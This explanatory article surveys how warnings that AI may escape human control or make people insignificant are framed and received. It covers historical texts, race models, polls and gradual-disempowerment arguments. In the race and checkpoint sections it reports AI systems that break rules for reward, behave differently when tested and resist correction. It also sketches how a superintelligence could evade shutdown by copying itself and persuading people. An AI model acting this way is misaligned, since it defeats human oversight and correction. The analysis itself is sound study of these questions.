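# How warnings that advanced AI will escape human control or make humans insignificant are framed for the public, and how they are received

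## What the warnings claim and what framing means

Researchers, campaigners and heads of AI companies have told the public that artificial intelligence may one day escape human control or leave people with nothing important to do. These warnings are part of a wider debate about catastrophic risk from AI. Unlike the technical literature, they are meant for newspaper readers, voters and legislators, few of whom read machine learning papers. The study of how speakers word the warnings and how audiences interpret them draws more on communication research and opinion polling than on computer science.

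In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the training of AI systems. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and human extinction, quote two phrases from it. One is about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In the other, the signatories ask whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". The phrases express two different claims. The control claim is that people will lose the ability to steer AI. The insignificance claim is that people will stop mattering to the economy, the state or the course of events.

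Either claim can be true without the other. An AI system might be impossible to correct or switch off but still need human crews to run power stations and chip factories. People would have lost control of it, but they would still matter because a strike would disrupt it. Alternatively, AI systems might obey their owners perfectly and do every job better and more cheaply than a person could. The owners would keep control, but nobody else's work would matter. An engineer who makes AI reliably obedient therefore answers the control claim but not the insignificance claim, and may even make insignificance more likely, because employers want to buy obedient machines.

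### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Some definitions are stricter. Brundage (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a system that "vastly exceeds" human intelligence in virtually all areas.

Loss of control is a state, however it comes about, in which humans can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems that shape their future. A takeover is loss of control caused by AI systems acting against human wishes, and speakers usually picture it as sudden. Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that human influence shrinks step by step, without a takeover, as institutions come to need people less. A race is competition between companies or countries in which each fears that slowing down would let a rival win. Speakers cite it to explain why even developers who believe AI is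 dangerous keep building it.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. The second meaning is easy to miss, so a speaker may be describing a future in which people are alive and well fed but have no say in anything, while the audience thinks the speaker means extinction. Risk analysts ordinarily multiply the size of a loss by its probability, but Bareis and colleagues argue that nobody can prove or disprove existential risk scenarios, so a critic can only ask how plausible they are. That seems right for a whole scenario but too strong for its parts, since researchers can test, for example, whether a given AI system resists correction.

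### Five early statements

Both claims are older than the electronic computer. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared, Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the pen name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. People keep improving whatever serves them, and so "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He imagined a fairly comfortable future for people. Man would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and the machines would treat him kindly because they would still need him to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce. The letter therefore makes the claim about losing control almost without the claim about insignificance,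 since the machines rule but still depend on people.

It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this. In the letter he jokes about courtship between steam engines, and near the end he calls for every machine to be destroyed. But he adds that if readers find this impossible, their servitude has already begun, and this point about dependence does not rely on the joke.

Butler allowed "the course of ages" for all this, but Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, expected it sooner. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) said that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, he said, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take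 control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing did not explain why machines would take control or describe a seizure of power. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, nevertheless lists the talk as a transition to "machine takeover", which is Muehlhauser's term rather than Turing's.

Neither man had explained how people would lose control of a machine they had made. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines, described two ways in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). First, a machine may finish its task before anybody understands what it is doing, so that human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Second, a machine pursues the goal that people put into it, which may not match what they want. Wiener imagined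 a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner by making more bottles than can be sold, and a military machine, trained on war games, that wins on points while sacrificing national survival. He also compared the machine to a slave. Masters want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but the more they get of one, the less they can count on the other.

The control claim depends on neither malice nor superintelligence. Wiener wrote that machines can outdo people at a task without surpassing human intelligence. Many later warnings combine loss of control with superintelligence, but doubting that superintelligence is possible does not refute the control claim. Wiener's evidence was weaker than his reasoning. He pointed to checkers programs that learned, in 10 to 20 hours, to beat the people who had programmed them, and concluded that such machines escape their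 makers' fully effective control. The programmers could no longer predict what the programs would do, but anyone could still have switched the machines off.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, contributed the mechanism that many warnings about superintelligence still use. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because the steps could get harder faster than the designers get cleverer, and the passage contains no argument against that. In one paragraph of an earlier report, *Speculations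 on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good had already said he expected both that after the explosion "it will no longer be necessary for people to work" and that how the machines handled the matter would decide between utopia and extermination.

By 2000 the worry had reached the computer industry. Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired*. A long quotation near the start separates the two claims more cleanly than any of the earlier texts do. In its scenario, machines can do everything better than people, and either they make their own decisions or humans keep control of them. If the machines decide, people drift into such dependence that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide", though nobody hands over power and no machine seizes it. If humans keep control,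 a tiny elite holds it, and the masses become "superfluous, a useless burden on the system" because human work is no longer necessary.

Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people, wrote that passage. Joy had read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which doesn't name Kaczynski until the next page. Joy then handed the book to friends and watched their faces as they found out. It was an informal test of how knowing who wrote a warning changes the way people judge it, which matters for every warning since.

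Joy added his own fear of an arms race over robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, driven by commerce as much as by governments, and wrote that "once such a race begins, it's very hard to end it". He proposed relinquishment, meaning that societies would give up certain lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons. In reply, Brown and Duguid recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. The comparison is a fair caution against forecasting from a technology's early years, but it does not address the reasoning about drift and dependence, which does not rely on a predicted date.

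### Frames and arguments

These five texts express the same fear but differ on nearly everything that should follow from it. Butler called for the destruction of all machines, while Turing recommended nothing. Wiener wanted people to be sure of the purposes they put into machines, Joy wanted them to stop some research, and Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon. Communication researchers describe such differences as differences in framing.

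Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication, gave the best-known definition of a frame in a 1993 article. He defined framing an issue as selecting some aspects of it and making them stand out in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A single sentence can contain several of these elements, and a text need not contain all four.

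One example is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They named extinction as the problem and did not mention unemployment or human insignificance. They gave the cause as "AI", without mentioning any company, investor or government. The comparison implies a moral judgement, because hardly anyone defends neglecting pandemics or nuclear war, so neglecting AI begins to look just as blameworthy. As a remedy, the signatories asked for priority but committed themselves to no particular measure.

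The statement could instead have read, "AI companies are racing each other towards machines that nobody can control, and governments should stop them." The danger is much the same in this version, but the conduct of particular firms is to blame, and the remedy would cost those firms money. A company head might understandably sign the original and balk at the rewording. The original wording was also easy to repeat. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, echoed the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" before the European Parliament that September.

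Unlike a frame, an argument has premises and a conclusion, and a critic can ask whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows. A frame influences an audience through what the speaker includes and leaves out, so it can leave them with a lopsided picture even if every statement in it is true.

The passage on the intelligence explosion in Good's paper, for example, is usually quoted only as far as its description of the first ultraintelligent machine as "the last invention that man need ever make". The film-maker James Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote it almost always drop both the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and the paper's opening line, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine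 early. Leaving out the condition makes the passage sound like a promise, while leaving out the opening line hides the fact that Good, a founding figure of these warnings, thought the machine necessary.

Not every such cut is meant to mislead. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also shortens the quotation, putting a full stop where Good's condition should begin. MIRI is a non-profit whose main subject is the danger of uncontrolled superintelligence, so it had every reason to keep the condition. Restoring the opening line can also mislead. Barrat reports that Good later changed his mind, and that in a 1998 note he suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

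Comparisons can also frame a warning. Wiener told the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and cannot stop it, to explain why a slow human may fail to halt a fast machine. Four years later Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man*, a feature for the business magazine *Fortune*, used the apprentice and Frankenstein's monster to illustrate an "age-old fear". Burck's readers therefore learn first that people have always worried about this, although he went on to write that the computer was giving the old fear some reality.

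### Why reception now matters

Butler wrote under a pen name in a colonial newspaper, and Turing spoke on a radio discussion programme. Neither had a product to sell or a regulator to face. As of late 2026, the heads of companies that build advanced AI issue such warnings themselves while continuing to build it, and polling organisations ask national samples about the claims. Listeners now have to judge the speaker's interests as well as the reasons given, since an executive who calls his own technology dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful. Pollsters have to choose their wording, because someone who says that AI might cause human extinction may or may not think people would still matter if it didn't.

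## The argument from competition to loss of control

Wiener and Good explained how people might lose control of a machine, and Joy explained why they might keep building it anyway. Many of today's warnings join the two explanations into one argument:

1. If development continues, AI systems will come to outperform humans at essentially all intellectual tasks.
2. Nobody yet knows how to keep such systems under human control.
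3. Competition stops any one developer from waiting until somebody does know.
4. Therefore humans will probably lose control, unless something binds the developers together.

### What each step relies on

The forecast that AI will overtake people rests on expert opinion and on a trend. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts saw a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and they add that estimates have since moved much earlier. They also note that AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering, which is arguably an early stage of Good's intelligence explosion. The equal chance that it takes longer or never happens is easily lost in public, because "will" makes a better headline than "may well". The date matters mostly because competitors would have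 little reason to race for something they expected to be a century away.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give the usual reasons for thinking such systems would be hard to control. Developers struggle to specify exactly what they want, which was the problem in Wiener's bottle factory example. Whatever its goal, a system will pursue it better if it stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps the goal unchanged, so it has a reason to resist correction. If it has also improved itself far beyond human ability, it will probably resist successfully.

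Rendall and colleagues add evidence from existing systems. Training rewards a system for what it does, but its reasons remain largely unknown. Some systems have knowingly broken their rules to get a reward. The leading systems can also often tell when they are being tested, and they sometimes behave differently as a result, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust.

Readers can easily miss the "yet" in the second premise. Nobody can control a superintelligence today, but that does not show how hard the problem is. Rose Hadshar, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

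No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, and more powerful models followed. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the American government set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. But developers who refuse to stop when asked may still be able to stop. In October 2026 the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* that leaders of some of these companies now call for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, as one would expect if they want to wait but won't do it alone.

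"Competition" also covers two different races, one between companies and one between countries. A government can restrain all the companies in its country by statute, but restraining countries would take a treaty because they have no government above them. A speaker who switches from companies to countries mid-sentence therefore changes what restraining the developers would require. A race between countries also requires a rival that is racing, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

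The argument concludes that humans will probably lose control, but its three premises don't establish that probability. Someone could accept all three and still think that developers will solve the control problem even while racing, or that the first failures will be small enough to learn from. To get from "nobody knows how" to the conclusion, a speaker has to add that the race leaves too little time, which is a judgement about probability.

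### The race as a game

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) were the first to model this kind of race formally, in *Racing to the Precipice*. A simpler game shows the core of the problem. Two players, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
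| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A gets more by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The game so far leaves out the risk of disaster. Suppose that if one or both players race, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that lowers each player's payoff by 10. This lowers each player's expected payoff by 2 in every cell where at least one player races.

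| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B pauses, A now does better by pausing (3) than by racing (2). If B races, A still does better by racing (−1) than by pausing (−2). Both pausing and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither player gains by changing course alone.

Which of these outcomes the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. At a 20% risk of disaster, A should pause only if B is more than 50% likely to pause too. At a 40% risk, B need only be more than 25% likely to pause. At 10% or less, no amount of trust makes pausing the better choice, because racing alone is at least as good for A as pausing together. If B is certain to race, pausing isn't worthwhile at any level of risk, since in this game one racer is as dangerous as two. So two people can accept every step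 of the public argument and still disagree about what to do, because one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 30%, or because one would trust an agreement with Beijing and the other would not.

*Racing to the Precipice* uses a more complex model, in which any number of teams compete. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The less care the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. The model also includes enmity between teams, which ranges from indifference to considering a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

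The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give a 50% chance of disaster when two teams have maximum enmity, neither knows any team's skill, including its own, and skill varies over the same range as care. With five teams the chance is 80%, and if the two teams halve their enmity it falls to zero. If the two hostile teams find out how skilled they both are, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that its rival is close behind, cuts corners. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements of real-world risk, but the direction of each effect is useful to know. In this model, for instance, publishing every laboratory's progress can increase the risk, even though it sounds like an obvious safety measure.

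In that model, a disaster is never worse than seeing a hated rival win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states and lets the harm from losing control exceed any gain from winning. They set the chance of catastrophe at 15% if a state that races wins, based on surveys of experts.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds. If the states rate loss of control as less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, either outcome is stable, as in the second table, and which one occurs depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races. If the loser of a safe race still gets 30% of what the winner gets, the thresholds drop to roughly 0.8 and 5.9.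 When one state is far ahead, it can also happen that the leader pauses while the other races to catch up.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants a moratorium, but two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The model also assumes that a state that pauses is perfectly safe and that, if it wins, it will build superintelligence without mishap. Somebody may learn to control such systems in the meantime, but nobody yet knows how. Roussel and colleagues also argue that states are coming to see loss of control as a worse outcome, but most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues, writing later, describe a Trump administration determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning.

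### Whether people could simply step in

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument and two other objections from interviews and opinion pieces. The distraction argument is more about public attention than about whether these premises are true. Three of these researchers also worked on the moratorium model, so the group's replies to the objections come from one side of the debate.

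According to one objection, the argument from human frailty, AI endangers humanity only in combination with human weaknesses such as haste, ignorance, selfishness and poor regulation, so people can reduce the danger by reducing those weaknesses. They have good reason to do that anyway, because careless or malicious people already do harm with existing AI. On this view, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

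Swoboda and colleagues answer that disaster could occur even if every researcher acted reasonably, if somebody later combines their separate results. If a defender calls that carelessness too, then every harm from technology counts as human frailty, and the advice to reduce frailty no longer gives any practical guidance. If the defender instead names the weaknesses that matter, identifying them may require studying the takeover scenarios after all. People may also be unable to overcome their weaknesses well enough, and with superintelligence they may get only one chance.

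The race game adds another difficulty, because its players can end up racing even though both reason correctly and neither wishes anyone harm. Wiser executives would not change that while the payoffs stayed the same. Swoboda and colleagues count the limitations of groups as frailties, so the outcome can be described as a collective frailty. But the remedy for this frailty is an enforceable agreement, which is what the people issuing the warning were asking for.

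According to the checkpoints argument, superintelligence may come and may have harmful goals, but people will have many chances to stop it. Steven Pinker wrote that anyone worried about a doomsday computer should not build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres until the entire economy was automated, and so would want to preserve people, much as Butler's machines did. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was talking about existential risk, though mainly from malicious use.

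Swoboda and colleagues see little hope of stopping a superintelligence once it exists. It could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, copy itself to many places and embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that shutting it down would do serious damage. Rendall and colleagues agree, and compare people controlling a determined superintelligence to small children controlling an adult. Much of this follows from defining a superintelligence as a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, since that would include evading an off switch. But dangerous systems that people can still stop would presumably come first, and neither paper establishes how long that period would last. If it lasted years, the checkpoints argument would look much stronger.

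Before superintelligence exists, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and agree not to. Developers may well disagree about whether they have reached that point, because they understand little about how their systems work and new abilities have already surprised them. Even if they agreed, Pinker addresses his advice not to build it to humanity as a whole, but each developer can decide only for itself. A developer that holds back leaves its rivals free to carry on.

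### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of the assumptions behind the argument. Their 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They argue that new methods may arrive quickly, but products take longer, and organisations take longer still to change how they work, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

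Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they dispute that loss of control follows. A capable system would first have to gain power, meaning the ability to change its environment, and then use that power against people. In their view, those who fear superintelligence have given up on stopping capable systems from gaining power, and so rely on alignment, the attempt to make powerful systems act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent systems from gaining that power. Engineers already have many ways to do this, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system at a set threshold, and rules that limit its access to what its task requires. People would also use AI to help them supervise AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any system will be meaningfully more capable than people with such help.

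They tied this view to a prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interest. A June 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, which Rendall and colleagues cite, provides some evidence against the prediction about persuasion. In the study, AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results do not clearly refute the prediction, because the essay had already discounted an experiment with charitable giving on the ground that people often give willingly.

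Narayanan and Kapoor point to earlier races between companies. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and airlines all went through periods of cutting corners on safety to keep up with competitors. They say these races ended once regulation made companies bear the cost of the harm they caused. Their recent example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the industry and its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence. They concede that social media turned out worse, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. Superintelligence might turn out worse still, because a regulator cannot make a company pay for a disaster after everyone has lost control.

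According to the Knight Institute essay, countries have no straightforward reason to race, because accidents caused by badly regulated AI mostly hurt the country that allowed them. In the game, the best choice depends on who bears the loss. If the expected loss stays at 2 but falls only on a player who races, racing against a pausing rival yields 2, compared with 3 for pausing. Racing against a racing rival yields −1, compared with 0 for pausing. Each player then does better by pausing, whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other.

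The disagreement over the warnings is therefore partly about who would suffer. A faulty medical system harms patients in the country that approved it, but nobody could confine a superintelligence to the country that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor can set that case aside because they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, where the pressure between countries would probably be greatest.

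The AI Futures Project, a Californian research group that published a scenario called *AI 2027*, disputes nearly all of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that control without alignment is enough. The blogger dkalish makes a narrower point in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that seems harder to answer. Some obstacles to rapid adoption are rules, and a government that believes it is in a race can lift them. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments do so by creating special economic zones. If that is realistic, belief in a race could remove some of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

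In May 2026 the two authors replied to the writer Derek Thompson in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Thompson agrees with them about the economy but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary measures. The two authors argue that limiting who may have powerful AI relies on a single barrier. Governments could try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by guarding enriched uranium, but rivals can match the leading AI systems within months. The authors would rather make society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals and power grids defend their computers and by screening orders for synthetic biology.

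That essay is about people misusing AI, and stronger defences are a less obvious answer to a system that acts on its own. Any plan to bind developers collectively still has the same problem, because it would have to restrain everyone who could catch up. But quick imitation might also help such a plan, because winning is worth less if a lead lasts only a few months. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a smaller prize makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

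### The race as a reason to hurry

People who want to speed up AI development also say that a race is under way. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 that it is important to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. As evidence, the think tank pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the West must not slow down while its adversaries speed up, precisely because AI is unlike any earlier technology.

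Someone can reason this way and still accept that AI is dangerous, if losing the race seems bad enough. Suppose that in the earlier game with the 20% risk, a player who pauses while the other races loses a further 8. Mutual pausing is still stable, but A should now pause only if B is more than 90% likely to pause, up from 50%. Describing a rival's victory as a catastrophe therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, even if nobody changes their mind about the risk from AI.

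Rendall and colleagues give three reasons not to hurry. First, at most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. Second, a race makes war more likely, because a state that fears its rival will soon gain a decisive lead may take risks to stop it, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Third, the winner may be unable to control what it has built. A supporter of racing could accept the danger of defeat or war as a normal part of competing with another great power, but the danger of losing control is harder to accept because the purpose of winning is to be in charge.

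American survey respondents have mostly rejected the case for hurrying. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned YouGov to put the "better us than China" argument to 1,118 people in five wordings. Vox, which published the results, reported that a majority rejected it every time. In one version, 67% favoured restricting how powerful AI models can become even though American companies might fall behind China, and 14% disagreed. The use of five wordings makes it less likely that one odd phrase produced the result. However, the sponsor was not neutral. Its director complained to Vox that technologists set society's direction in an extremely undemocratic way.

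Three years later the preference looked much the same. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73% put safe development first and 23% chose staying ahead. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, carried by the Los Angeles Times, about 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, and Republicans were more likely to say so than Democrats. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press she could not see why Americans had to do something just because another country was.

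These questions measure different things. AP-NORC's respondents rated each goal separately and could call both very important, so their answers do not show what they would give up for either. Reuters/Ipsos had people choose between safety and staying ahead but, as far as the published percentages show, without stating a downside. The YouGov question did state one, that American companies might fall behind. It comes closest to the choice in the game, because falling behind implies that China carries on. But a respondent who accepts that American companies might fall behind has not necessarily accepted that China might build a superintelligence first, and advocates of racing say that this is the choice Americans face.

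## The argument that humans become insignificant

The race argument relies on AI systems that nobody can control. According to another argument, most people could lose all influence over their future even if engineers solve the control problem. It develops the half of Joy's quotation in which a small elite controls the machines and everybody else becomes superfluous. Its proponents have to explain why governments and companies that now look after people, however imperfectly, would stop while their machines obeyed every instruction.

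### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest explanation. Kulveit and colleagues say that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. But the institutions also depend on human work, taxes and cooperation, so whoever runs them has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing, even between elections. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting does. They think people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a state or an economy without it.

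Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. The two figures are connected because most people depend on wages to buy things. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but somebody still has to know what to calculate. AI may take over the rest too. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would then be slower and more expensive than its rivals, so managers would hand decisions to AI even if they would rather not. Students and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would speed up the replacement. As people earned less they would buy less, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

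In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Rising wages in the early years would therefore not be evidence against the argument. This makes the argument awkward to test, because the clearest evidence would come after people had lost most of their bargaining power.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that check and might let a government stop a protest before it started. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might no longer understand the rules well enough to use them against the state.

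The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas need people to believe them and pass them on, so an ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and later models from other companies took on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and the example shows only that a character can spread from one model to another with a lot of human help. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed the paper's co-author David Duvenaud for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, called culture perhaps the hardest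 part of the argument to understand.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these institutions have on each other can work against people as well as for them. The state might regulate companies and public opinion might restrain the state, but companies that profit from replacing workers could also use their money to shape policy and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades.

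In the milder of two outcomes the paper describes, people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, but have less and less influence over what the economy produces or what the government does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the milder outcome an enormous loss of human potential, which fits the part of the definition of existential risk that does not involve extinction.

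In this account, nobody plots against humanity and no AI system disobeys. But a weaker incentive to serve people could still leave them some influence, and the paper does not establish how much. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people would most likely lose touch with the state gradually, until a coup or something like it finished the process quickly. Gradual disempowerment would then prepare the way for a takeover by humans or machines.

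### States that live on oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make the argument about the state more concrete by comparing AI with oil. In their view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers and employees, and can threaten whoever is in power, by voting or revolting. A government funded by oil needs that money much less. It must extract the oil and get it to a port, but it would earn nothing from better schools for people who don't do that work. Countries rich in natural resources often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect a similar "intelligence curse" once AI brings in the money that workers used to bring in.

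An invented country shows how the incentive changes. Its government collects 100 billion a year in tax, 12 billion from companies and, for simplicity, the other 88 billion from people. The company share is close to the 2022 average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue. The government can spend 10 billion either on schools and clinics, which raise people's earnings and therefore their taxes by 15%, or on power stations, which raise company taxes by 15%. Years later, AI firms do most of the work, so people pay only 20 billion in tax and companies pay 130 billion.

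| Billions a year | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes from people | 88 | 20 |
| Taxes from companies | 12 | 130 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 150 |
| Extra tax from 10 spent on schools and clinics | 13.2 | 3 |
| Extra tax from 10 spent on power stations | 1.8 | 19.5 |

At first the schools and clinics more than pay for themselves. They stop doing so once taxes from people fall below about 67 billion, even though the government ends up with 50% more revenue and could afford them more easily. Companies now provide 87% of that revenue, so ministers would worry more about an AI firm moving abroad than about a teachers' strike. Countries without AI firms would be worse off, because their governments would lose the taxes on wages and gain little in return.

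The example leaves out voting and revolt, and real oil states show how much these matter. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The source of the money can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear their subjects might otherwise overthrow them, as in Oman.

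Norway, which gets about 30% of state revenue from oil, did better still. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere. This is encouraging for today's rich democracies, which resemble Norway more than Equatorial Guinea.

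Drago and Laine think the comparison with oil is too optimistic. Oil replaces tax revenue, but an oil state still needs people to run its offices and its army, and AI could replace those people too. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. The threat of revolt helped Omanis, but surveillance and cheap drones might let rulers ignore such a threat. All of this is plausible, but it means that the oil states are evidence for only part of the argument, since no state has yet done without people altogether.

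### The argument for general readers

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has made a related argument to a wider audience. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2023) called for a decision not to build superhuman general-purpose AI. He expanded this into a longer essay, *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025. It urges governments to ensure that AI remains a tool, "rather than a new species that replaces and eventually supplants us". The "gates" are limits on AI that is at once smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. Aguirre proposes caps on computing power, stricter liability and safety standards. A scrolling version, meant to take a few minutes, warns that such systems could end up "outcompeting not just individuals but humanity itself".

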